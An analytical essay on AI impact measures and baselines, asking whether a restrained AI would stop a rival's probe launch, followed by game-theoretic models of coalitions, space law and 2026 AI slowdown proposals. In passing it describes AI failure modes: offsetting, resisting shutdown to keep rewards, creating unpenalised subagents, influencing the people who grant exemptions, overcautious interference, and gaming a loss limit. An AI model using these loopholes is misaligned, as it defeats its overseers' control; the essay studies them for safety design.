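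Nobody has tested an impact measure on anything like a rival's launch. The experiments involve objects such as sushi and vases, so most of what follows about launches is inferred from those experiments and from the definitions of the measures. The closest discussion is an Arbital passage about using a low-impact AI to stop a hostile one.

### The world as it was at the start

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the AI started running. That world had no interstellar probes, so a launch by anyone would move the world permanently away from the baseline. The AI would incur a penalty for a rival's launch and therefore have a reason to prevent it.

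It would have the same reason to prevent nearly everything else. This is why, in a sushi restaurant simulated by Krakovna and colleagues, agents took the customer's dish even though they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. An AI guarding the galaxy in this way might also stop people from opening mines or building towns. The forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* calls this fault "clinginess". A clingy agent treats every change as its own responsibility, so it may take precautions anywhere its influence can reach.

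One type of agent in the restaurant did leave the dish alone. Its penalty depended only on whether it could return to the exact starting state. That was impossible whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and the agent gained nothing by interfering. The real world never returns to an earlier state either, so an AI with this crude measure would have no reason to stop a launch or hold back from its own.

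Measuring impact from the starting state therefore protects the galaxy only if the measure is finer, but a finer measure makes the AI interfere with everyone. Few backers would keep a system that shut down their own factories along with the rival's launcher.

### The world in which the AI never acted

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI never starts. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that both worlds are real possibilities. If the rival would have launched in the world without the AI, the launch is part of the baseline, and preventing it changes the future of a whole galaxy.

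Arbital describes the same problem for an AI that helps save the Earth from a paperclip-maker. Success would have a vast impact, because many galaxies would otherwise become paperclips. The AI might therefore choose a plan that was likely to fail, or restore the danger to its previous level, for example by building machines that generate hostile AIs at random.

In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), wrote that a baseline describes what happens by default, which may not be what should happen. If nobody deploys an AI and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the AI's impact. By the same reasoning, a restrained AI is not responsible for a launch that would have happened without it.

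The answer changes if the AI helped cause the launch. Suppose the rival bought its launcher from the restrained AI and could not have built one itself. Without the AI, there would be no launch, so the AI has a reason to prevent it.

It is also hard to know what the world would be like without the AI. A commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out that if an AI did nothing, people would probably conclude that its design had failed and try another. The replacement might have stopped the rival, in which case stopping the rival now would have little impact, or it might have launched probes itself. Whether the AI may act would then depend on its guess about what a replacement that hasn't been built would do.

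### The world in which the AI stops acting now

The third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. If the AI does nothing now, the rival launches in a month, so the baseline again includes the launch, this time regardless of who caused it.

Vika gives the example of an AI driving along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. When the AI accelerates, it incurs a penalty for the collision that will follow if it does nothing more. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so driving on incurs no penalty, but braking probably does. Similarly, an AI that sold a launcher to a rival might incur a penalty at the time of the sale, if it foresaw the launch, but it would have no reason to intervene afterwards.

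This baseline also works badly for an AI acting as a guard. Suppose the AI has kept the rival grounded for ten years by patrolling its launch site. If the AI stops today, the rival launches, so each day of patrolling counts as preventing a launch. The self-driving car approaching a bend had the same problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, suggest that experts could design a safer default for such tasks, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. For the guard, the default might be to keep patrolling, but then the experts would have decided in advance that the rival may not launch.

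### Would a launch of its own count for less?

An impact-averse AI can avoid a penalty for causing part of a disaster if its baseline already includes that disaster. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if doing nothing would lead to a car crash, an AI driver incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. In the same way, the restrained AI might incur no penalty for launching if a rival is about to launch.

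One of the measures Armstrong and Levinstein propose can quantify this. It takes a list of questions about the world and finds the largest change the AI makes to the probability of any answer. Suppose the only question is whether there will be self-replicating probes around other stars in a million years. The AI is 90% sure that the rival will launch unless stopped, and it would certainly succeed if it disabled the launcher or launched probes itself.

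| Baseline | Impact of doing nothing | Impact of disabling the launcher | Impact of launching its own probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| AI never acted | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| AI never acted, and the rival got its launcher from the AI | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| AI stops acting now | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the second and fourth rows, joining the launch counts as a ninth as much impact as preventing it. This could change what the planet-mapping AI from the first section does. Its task reward was 0.99 for launching probes and 0.90 for building a telescope. Suppose the weight on impact is now 1 and the telescope has no impact on the question. Without a rival, launching scores 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the AI builds the telescope. If a rival's launch is 90% likely, launching scores 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, and the AI still builds the telescope. At 95%, launching scores 0.94, and the AI launches.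 Building the telescope and disabling the rival's launcher never scores higher than building the telescope alone.

Two impact-averse AIs could both launch, even without an unrestrained rival, if each expects the other to launch regardless. Arbital describes a similar case in which two AIs have the same task and each is ready to take over if the other does nothing. Each concludes that its own work makes almost no difference, though together they have a very large impact.

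A longer list of questions would make the restrained AI's own launch count as a bigger impact, because some of the questions would distinguish its probes from the rival's. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* makes a similar point about an asteroid about to hit the Earth. Under the penalty proposed there, an AI could cause the disaster without a penalty only if it did so at the same time, in the same way and to the same objects as the asteroid would have. To get the full discount, the restrained AI would have to send nearly identical probes to the same stars on the rival's schedule. The extra questions wouldn't make it any easier to stop the rival, though.

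Impact measures based on abilities differ in how much they penalize stopping the rival. Attainable utility preservation counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it would penalize the AI for keeping the many options that a galaxy full of the rival's probes would rule out. Relative reachability counts only losses, so stopping the rival should add very little penalty beyond that for the damage to the launcher.

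The vase experiment supports this inference. Krakovna and colleagues tested a version of relative reachability that ignored how long it would take to reach a state. Taking the vase off the belt was reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had no reason to put the vase back. This kind of penalty is the best candidate for letting a restrained AI stop a rival without breaking its own rule.

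Unfortunately, it could also reduce the penalty for a launch by the AI itself. To account for delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two futures in which the AI does nothing further, giving later moments less weight. Suppose the weight falls by 1% a day and the rival is 30 days from launching. In the baseline, the AI could still keep the galaxy empty during those 30 days, which carry 26% of the total weight. If the AI launched today, it would lose that option for only those 30 days, so the penalty would be about a quarter of what it would be without a rival. On the day before the rival's launch, the penalty would be 1% of that amount.

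The penalty would then do little to determine whether the AI should stop the rival or get to the stars first. That would depend mostly on the AI's task, and an AI meant to map planets would do better by launching.

### Undoing its own work

A large enough reward could make an AI disable the launcher despite the penalty. But if the baseline is the world in which it never acted, the AI keeps incurring a penalty while the rival stays grounded. Once it has collected its reward, it has a reason to repair the launcher, just as the agent in the vase experiment returned the vase to the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. A commenter on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* sees the same danger in an AI that deflects an asteroid, because everything the survivors do afterwards departs from the baseline.

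The third baseline removes this reason, but also removes good reasons for undoing things. Lindner and colleagues discuss an AI that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The AI incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty, so the AI has no reason to close it. An AI that unlocked a launch site for repairs would likewise have no reason to lock it again.

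Vika suggests keeping the second baseline and rewarding the AI for as long as its task stays done. The AI would then receive a reward for each day the launcher stayed disabled. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the AI ignore other side effects. Many tasks are never clearly complete. And an AI that keeps receiving rewards has a reason to avoid shutdown, which is especially worrying if it is powerful enough to stop its rivals from launching.

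Naiff and Goel see some merit in a compromise that compares outcomes over a limited period. The AI would clean up recent, temporary effects but would not reverse older changes that other people had come to rely on. However, it could ignore any effect that came after the period ended. A designer concerned about probes would therefore need a very long period, which would bring back most of the trouble with offsetting.

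### Losing restraint from within

A restrained AI could create an unrestrained rival by building a second agent without its impact penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures*, Armstrong considers this loophole much more damaging to the spirit of attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an AI's power, than to that of relative reachability.

Naiff and Goel add that the second agent must be outside the first one's control when it begins to act, because otherwise its actions would count as the first one's own. A measure based on the state of the world instead of the AI's abilities avoids the problem, because probes around a star count no matter who sent them.

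Restraint could therefore disappear even without a competitor or a careless backer. Impact-averse AIs might still appear to run most of the economy after the important work had passed to systems with no impact penalty, and someone counting the AIs that had a penalty would not notice the change.

People can take the place of the second agent. *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* describes a tradeoff that may be impossible to avoid. If the penalty includes what people do in response to the AI, the AI has a reason to control them, but if those responses are left out, the AI can get people to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. The post reports finding no way, without difficult value judgements, to distinguish an AI that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something ordinary, after which the person decides to break it.

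The same choice affects whether the AI can warn anyone about the launch. If people would stop the rival after a warning, a penalty that included their reaction would count the warning as a very large impact. Leaving their reaction out of the penalty would let the AI give the warning, but also let it frighten people into a war.

### Asking for permission

The obvious remedy is for the AI to ask a human. Arbital suggests that even if an impact measure doesn't separate good effects from bad ones, it could rank a plan's effects by size, so that the AI can ask its operators about the largest. Lindner and colleagues describe a related method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in which an AI chooses the most informative questions to ask a human overseer about which features of its surroundings it may change.

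Requests about launches would be rare enough for people to consider each one. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, such as moving around, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Preventing atypical actions interferes much less with an AI's ordinary work than preventing typical ones. A restrained AI could therefore run its factories without supervision and ask only before it disabled somebody's launcher, which would hardly slow its growth. The main drawback is delay in an emergency. Here people have a month to decide, but they might have only minutes if the AI discovered a secret launch at the last moment.

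They would also have to decide how much to permit. Arbital points out that exempting every consequence of an approved task allows too much. If an AI used self-replicating machines for the approved task of painting cars pink, the exemption would also cover whatever those machines did next. Similarly, permission to stop one launch might become permission to occupy every launch site permanently. An AI that plans ahead may also have a reason to influence the people who grant its exemptions.

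### Exemptions planned in advance

Armstrong and Levinstein would build exceptions into the impact penalty. In one design, the penalty ignores the content of a single message from the AI but covers everything else it does. The AI could tell people where to aim a laser at the launcher, and they would decide whether to fire. This blocks the AI's other routes to influence, but the message could still be dangerous.

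A second design makes the exemption depend on success. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its designers later announce whether that stock did better than all the others. Without the AI, they would have picked at random and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The AI must keep its impact low compared with the world in which the random pick succeeded. It can therefore recommend the best stock, as a lucky random pick could have, but the exemption doesn't allow it to change anything else.

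This could work well against a secret launch. Suppose the rival has hidden its launcher on one of a thousand asteroids, and people have time to search only one. The AI names the right asteroid, and people disable the launcher. The result is very similar to what would have happened if they had guessed correctly, so the AI incurs little or no penalty for the advice. But people must be able to disable the launcher themselves. If only the AI could do it, the same result would almost never happen without it, and Armstrong and Levinstein warn against relying on comparisons with worlds that are too unlikely.

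### Penalties for harm that the AI allows

Designers could also penalise the AI for a launch it fails to prevent. The baseline would be a galaxy without probes, whatever the rival would otherwise have done. This would give the AI a reason both to stop the rival and not to launch probes itself.

However, the designers would have to specify what ought to happen, and the low-impact approach was supposed to spare them that. Vika notes that specifying this usually takes human input for each environment, which researchers on impact measures generally try to avoid. If the designers counted every harm that the AI could have prevented, the AI would again interfere with everyone. Counting only launches would avoid that, but the designers would again have to list forbidden outcomes, even though the list would be very short.

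The AI would also have to act on suspicion. Naiff and Goel think an AI that believes a person might commit a crime should avoid restraining them, even if doing so might do a little good on balance, because the impact is high and the value is debatable. Disabling a spacecraft that might be carrying a probe is similar, but the stakes are much higher. Suppose the penalty is 1 for allowing a probe to launch and 0.1 for disabling a ship without one. The AI would then disable any ship it thought had more than about a 9% chance of carrying a probe, and near that threshold about ten out of every eleven ships it disabled would not be carrying one. Their owners might well regard the AI as the aggressor.

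### Who would be deciding?

If the AI needs permission to stop a launch, its backer or someone else with the authority to grant permission decides. Someone who can authorise an attack on a launcher can probably also authorise a launch. Impact aversion would then prevent the AI from launching on its own initiative and give people time to reconsider, but it would not stop a backer who wanted to launch. Designers could make the AI accept permission only for preventing launches, but a determined backer could still replace it with an AI without that limit.

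With planned exemptions, the designers decide in advance what kind of help the AI may give, and the people it advises decide whether to act on the advice. Those people may be slower than an AI acting alone, but they keep control of the weapon.

An impact-averse AI would decide for itself whether to stop a launch only if it were penalized for allowing launches, and it would then stop its own backer as readily as a rival. Companies and governments would have little reason to pay for such a system unless they already wanted nobody to launch. To stop launches reliably, the AI would also need power over everyone who could build a launcher, and attainable utility preservation is meant to keep an AI from gaining that kind of power.

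## Could agreement among restrained agents keep restraint stable?

One restrained AI may have neither the permission nor the power to stop a rival's launch. Several restrained parties, either AIs or the companies and states behind them, could agree not to launch and to work together to stop anyone who tries. The agreement would last only if each party wanted to keep it or the others could deter that party from breaking it.

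### When each party prefers restraint

Suppose A and B can each launch probes or hold back. If neither launches, each gets 3 points, because they can share the stars later without a race. If only one launches, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both launch, each gets 2, because they waste resources racing each other. The tables list A's points first.

| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
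| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A launches | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by launching whether B holds back (4 instead of 3) or launches (2 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore launch and get 2, though each would have received 3 if both had held back.

In an earlier example, an AI's launch had an impact of 1 in an otherwise empty galaxy, but only 0.1 if a rival would probably fill the galaxy anyway. If both parties now have an impact penalty with a weight of 2, each loses 2 points for launching alone and 0.2 points for launching alongside the other.

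| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A launches | 2, 1 | 1.8, 1.8 |

This is an assurance game. Each party prefers to hold back if the other does (3 against 2), but still prefers to launch if the other launches (1.8 against 1). A's choice therefore depends on p, the chance that B will hold back. A is indifferent when

3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1.8(1 − p)

which gives p = 4/9, so A holds back if it is at least 44% confident in B. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 2, A would need to be 81% confident. With a weight below 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

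Some penalties are no smaller when an AI joins a launch that would happen anyway. Two AIs with such a penalty would each get a payoff of 0 for launching together, so each would hold back whatever the other did, and they would not need an agreement. Their owners might still need one if they want the stars left alone but would hate to see a rival take them, since those preferences are much the same as those of the parties in the second table.

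Impact aversion does nothing to the preferences of an outsider who values expansion itself. Suppose B is such an agent and gets nothing from holding back:

| | B holds back | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 1, 4 |
| A launches | 2, 0 | 1.8, 2 |

B launches whether or not A does. An ordinary unrestrained rival, with the payoffs in the first table, would sign an enforceable agreement because it values mutual restraint at 3 and a race at only 2. B, the locust-like rival, prefers the race, so A can't deter it by threatening to launch too and has to threaten to stop it.

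### How large and how fast a coalition has to be

A simple model shows how the size of a coalition and its speed depend on each other. Suppose restrained parties control a share s of all industry and one defector controls the rest. To disable the defector's launcher, they need k times the defector's resources. Once the defector breaks the agreement, its industry doubles every τ months while theirs stays the same size. If the coalition acts D months later, it succeeds only if

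s ÷ (1 − s) ≥ k × 2^(D/τ)

and only if the probes haven't left. With a doubling time of one month, the coalition needs at least these shares:

| | Acts at once | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher easy to disable (k = 1/3) | 25% | 40% | 73% | 96% |
| Evenly matched (k = 1) | 50% | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| Launcher well defended (k = 3) | 75% | 86% | 96% | 99.5% |

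If industry doubled only once a year, the last column would be 32%, 59% and 81%, so slower growth would make an agreement much easier to keep.

A coalition with 60% of all industry is too weak, even on the first day, to stop a defector with a well-defended launcher. A coalition with 90% has about seven weeks to stop it, and one with 99% has about five months.

In the assurance game, A does better by holding back if there is at least a 44% chance that B's launch won't happen. If B is certain to try, the coalition must have at least that chance of detecting the attempt and stopping it in time. If it needs two weeks to respond after detection, the 90% coalition needs about a 42% chance of detecting the attempt in any given month. The 99% coalition has more time to detect it, so a 12% chance each month is enough.

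A 44% chance of being stopped would not by itself deter the rival that values expansion, because it can expect 2.2 points from trying and nothing from holding back. It would be better off holding back only if it stood to lose more than 5 points by failing. A rich company might have that much to lose, but an AI that expects its owners to replace it next month might not.

The model optimistically assumes that the coalition acts as a single agent. Each member would prefer that the others do the policing, and some members' impact penalties might rule it out.

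### New members

An agreement between existing parties does not bind an AI that someone builds later. Suppose every other agent able to launch has an independent 1% chance of doing so. The chance that none of n agents launches is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below about 44% once there are more than 80 of them. If each agent's chance is 0.1%, it takes more than 810 agents to fall below the same level.

AIs can multiply far past either number, but copies of one system are not independent. A thousand copies of a well-tested AI might add little risk if the original is sound, but they might all defect at once if it isn't. A coalition would therefore care more about new designs and new owners than about the number of machines. It could also admit new agents freely and control launchers instead, since launchers are harder to copy than software.

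### Commitments that others can believe

In an assurance game, anything that makes others more confident helps keep restraint stable. *How to make the future better*, an essay on improving the long-term future, suggests protecting national sovereignty after AGI arrives, so that other countries feel less need to race for it. A restrained coalition could likewise promise not to use its dominance against countries that didn't expand into space.

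Parties to an agreement can also limit how quickly a defector could advance. *AI 2040 Plan A* introduces a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The deal relies partly on deterrence, since each side can destroy the other's computing power. One commenter thought it would be a mistake to adopt a stricter variant that froze AI capabilities while chip factories kept expanding, because a party that left the deal could then advance very quickly. Fewer chips, and a ban on research into more efficient ones, would give everyone else time to negotiate a new deal.

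A ban on interstellar probes would likewise be fragile if every party kept a finished launcher and a stockpile of probes. If a defector had to build them first, the coalition would have more time to notice.

A third approach is to remove the prize for being first. In the scenario's epilogue, everyone receives a ticket to a share of the reachable universe. If others respected these shares, a party would gain nothing by launching early. Dividing the universe this way would also give restrained parties the right to leave their own share empty, which they otherwise lack.

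Some commenters disliked the idea of giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists, who might use AI to keep their descendants faithful forever. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out contest for the future, and that religious toleration had worked better than most other deals people had tried. The first objection is an obstacle to agreement, because parties who would accept an empty galaxy may not accept one filled by their opponents.

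### Do many low-impact agents have a low impact together?

Even if every member keeps to its own impact penalty, together they may do something none of them could do alone. Suppose five restrained AIs each make the same part for a launcher that needs only three of the five. The launch would still have gone ahead if any one AI had done nothing, so each has an impact of 0. But their combined impact is 1, because there would have been no launch if all five had done nothing.

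Agents with limited impacts can together exceed the sum of their limits. In this example, all five limits are zero, yet the agents' combined impact is greater than zero.

A coalition could instead compare the world with one in which none of its members acted. It would then have to decide how to divide the penalty. If each AI bore the full penalty, none would help build the launcher, but they might also refuse ordinary work, because each would be penalized for the effects of an entire economy. If a million suppliers split a total penalty of 2 equally, each would bear two millionths of a point, and almost any payment would outweigh that.

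The coalition could also limit total impact and divide the allowance equally among its members. Members would then have a reason to keep newcomers out, since each arrival would shrink everyone's share. An AI could make nine copies of itself and claim ten shares. Giving shares to owners instead of AIs would prevent this, unless owners could gain extra shares just as easily by founding new companies.

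All of these schemes require the AIs to take account of one another. Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to make each AI indifferent to the others would rule that out.

### Agreement before departure

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson considers what settlers at the edge of a wave of colonisation will be like in a million years. Some might strip each star system as fast as they can, while others might want to disturb it as little as possible. He argues that the mix of the two depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial period.

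At one extreme, a stable central government might last a million years, with every colonist working to keep its neighbours, its descendants and itself from changing. If all the colonists wanted to expand slowly, they would. Without such coordination, the fastest settlers end up at the frontier, as in Hanson's 1998 model.

The crucial period begins when competitive interstellar settlement first becomes possible. While the economy around the Sun is still growing or innovating quickly, later expeditions can be richer and more advanced, and can overrun anyone who left early. Once growth slows, everyone has roughly the same technology, and later expeditions can't catch up with earlier ones. Long-range weapons also become easier to dodge. When enough different settlers are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from home no longer affect them.

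A coalition that agrees never to launch has to stop a defector before it leaves, because the reprisals Hanson describes are themselves interstellar expeditions.

In Hanson's account, competition may favour "threads", groups of colonists who follow the same path, avoid aiming for the same stars and keep outsiders away. But these groups cooperate to expand faster. Behind the frontier, the first colonists to stay at a star can repel invaders indefinitely, and selection has little influence on what they are like. Some might leave their surroundings alone, though settlers passing through would probably have already used the best resources.

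Hanson gives these assumptions at least a 5% chance of describing at least 5% of our descendants, so the account is more useful as a baseline than as a forecast. It requires many generations of short hops, and Armstrong and Sandberg's direct flights to other galaxies would avoid them.

*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) also finds that expansion favours exploitative settlers. It compares "parasitic" civilisations with mutualistic ones in a simulation of the Galaxy. Slow interstellar travel roughly doubled the peak number of parasites, and parasitism became the most common strategy when the maximum speed was a ten-thousandth of light speed. But the model lets civilisations travel faster the more parasitic they are, so this result follows partly from its assumptions.

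Sandberg's work on races finds that fast settlement needs few resources, but he still doubts that settlement would be harmless without rules. He warns that the ability to enforce coordination disappears over large distances, so groups need good ground rules before they lose contact. Most of the value of resources may lie in using them in the very distant future, when a colder universe would allow far more computation for the same energy, so groups that used everything early in a conflict could lose a factor of 10³⁰.

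*Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) considers what happens when law enforcers pursue criminals through space, or when a powerful group tries to constrain a weaker one. It assumes that the groups can expand their manufacturing to use any new resources and can copy natural processes. A group would then likely either flee at a large fraction of light speed or expand in every direction to claim as much as possible. Mass expansion can also prevent others from escaping. Both options would be fairly easy for any space-faring group of reasonable size, so the result may depend on who expands first. A restrained coalition has ruled out expansion, so it could not pursue a defector that gets away.

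Some writers doubt that distance makes enforcement hopeless. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) leaves open whether interstellar political institutions are possible or anarchy is inevitable, and adds that a colony founded as a liberal democracy might not remain one. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, argues that delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. It argues that only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres fears.

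That is a fair objection to treating all of space alike, but it helps a government willing to settle nearby stars more than a coalition that isn't, because ancient empires could at least follow a message with an army.

### A guard on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman", to enforce a few rules at its destination. The AI would protect property, prevent weapons that could destroy the universe, and prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Enforcement would then not depend on punishment from other galaxies, which would arrive millions of years late and which each galaxy's inhabitants would prefer to leave to others.

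The nightwatchman would have to remain more powerful than anyone else in its colony. It might monitor heavy industry and check that every new superintelligence was either aligned with it or unable to interfere. Every probe would have to carry a copy of it, and it could block launches that broke rules against wasteful racing. The first launches might have to wait until people had thought carefully about the design and settled it.

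Forethought argues that some system of this kind is necessary even if defenders have the advantage in space, because a single rogue star system could do enormous damage. Among billions of galaxies, even a very unlikely failure would happen somewhere.

The proposal's supporters list several serious drawbacks. A bad set of rules could last forever, and making the rules easy to change might leave them unable to stop anybody. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one fault, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one fails. If a single design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 99% chance that no colony escapes control. With 1,000 independent designs, each with that same 1% chance, an escape is practically certain. One colony that ignores the rules may be enough to fill a galaxy, so a coalition that cared mainly about preventing this would prefer a single well-tested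 design and accept the small chance of total failure.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once every reachable star was settled and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that they would enforce only the narrow rules.

The proposal is a compromise for impact-averse AI because it delays the launch and could protect an empty star from being taken, but still assumes that probes will eventually be sent. An AI that refused to launch might accept a similar guard on every factory in the Solar System, since those guards would not need to leave it.

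### The price of central control

Carlsmith is uneasy about what such controls would involve. To prevent locust-like agents from winning, someone might have to ban the creation of such agents and limit settlement, reproduction, technological progress and military power. Carlsmith compares this to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

He doubts this would be easy. Selection acts on ideas and organisations as well as on agents, and a government would have to foresee where competition might reappear, including within itself. He also doubts that people would get the kind of control they intended. They might get a totalitarian state, or a stagnant one that kept out newcomers as a guild does. Even so, he thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition.

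Conditions in space might make tyranny easier. *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* argues that lethal surroundings will force settlers to accept far more regulation than anyone needs on Earth, and that their dependence on one another will give rulers more ways to control them. The laws and institutions that protect settlers' freedom might have to be so extensive that they become despotic too.

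Some critics think the danger from competition is too small to justify such measures. Torres predicted that space settlement would produce many posthuman species living in permanent fear of war. The reply to Torres argues that aggression and territorial behaviour come from natural selection, so beings that no longer evolve biologically would leave them behind. It adds that the same fears would justify repressive control on Earth even if nobody went to space.

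The point about repression is good, but the argument about aggression doesn't remove the problem for restraint. An AI could displace others by growing faster, without being hostile to them. According to the reply itself, an AI that maximises spaceships would easily defeat one that maximises paperclips, and would spread its values through the universe. An AI that wanted no interstellar spaceships would presumably do no better than the paperclip-maker.

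*Against the Empire* (2008) argues that interstellar expansion will probably always take a lot of resources, and that the amount needed rises exponentially when others oppose it. A coalition might then succeed by making launches require more resources, without having to stop every one. But Armstrong and Sandberg later estimated that a few hours of the Sun's energy output could power launches to every accessible galaxy, which makes this strategy much less likely to work against a rival with a Dyson swarm.

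A commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value, because settled places would probably be easy to defend. On that estimate, controls that reduced that value by more than a fifth would do more harm than good. But the estimate assumes that people plan to settle the stars themselves. Easy defence wouldn't help someone who wants the stars left empty, because locusts could defend the places they settled too.

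### The Outer Space Treaty

The closest existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. Article II forbids any country to appropriate outer space, the Moon or other celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means.

The treaty restricts ownership much more than travel. Article I gives all countries the freedom to explore and use space, so nothing in the treaty clearly forbids a probe to another star. The treaty is less clear on whether a probe may take an asteroid apart to copy itself. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws that let companies own the material they extract. The Artemis Accords, principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, state that extraction is not in itself national appropriation.

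Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and supervise it. A government could use this duty to refuse a licence for self-replicating probes. The duty would be less useful against an AI that no government controlled or a government that wanted the launch.

The treaty also provides no inspectors for spacecraft factories and no penalties, and a country can leave it after giving a year's notice. If industry doubled every month, a country that began to expand on the day it gave notice would have about 4,000 times as much industry by the time it could leave. The ban on appropriation has lasted more than half a century, but in that time nobody could have made much money by taking a celestial body.

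*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) surveys the law for nearer parts of space to see what it implies for missions to other stars. It judges proposals by whether they fit international law, international relations and practical limits. A permanent ban on launches might be compatible with international law but fail on the other two criteria. In *Space governance*, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, argues that a serious delay may need more international agreement than anyone can get, because companies want a share of a growing industry and governments worry about rivals' weapons and reconnaissance. It considers early agreement on how to divide property and restrict weapons more promising.

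### The attempt to slow AI down in 2026

AI companies have recently tried to arrange a joint slowdown. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted all AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a three-step plan that autumn. Under it, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

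A joint slowdown could conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors because companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more. But parties in an assurance game need to know one another's intentions, and if talking is legally risky, they may race even though all of them would rather slow down. Companies that agreed not to launch probes could have the same legal problem, because their agreement might keep resources from space scarce and expensive.

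In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a slowdown that each company could carry out separately. Developers would adopt common limits and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The main measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pachocki admitted that this loss is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture progress made outside pretraining.

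Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, gives two comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

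Developers could also make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They consider the limit worthwhile but think other proposals are better. Kaplan's third concern is that limiting pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

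A defector could evade an impact penalty in similar ways. If a treaty limited the mass of self-replicating machinery in space, a defector could build lighter machines or keep the factories on Earth until just before launch. Inspectors would have to measure how soon a party could launch, which is much harder than measuring the mass of its equipment.

Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for an agreement. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter article *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic apparently expects to accept a longer delay if its competitors have to accept it too, as a party in an assurance game would. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, which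 is weak evidence that its investors did not object.

Amodei's aims are still very different from impact aversion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also describes a way to encourage caution without an agreement. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often then become more interested in the practice. This can make restraint profitable while talented people are scarce and care about safety, but it would stop working if AIs replaced the recruits.

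A slowdown is hard to sustain if companies can't check on one another. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Outside evaluators would help verify the figures.

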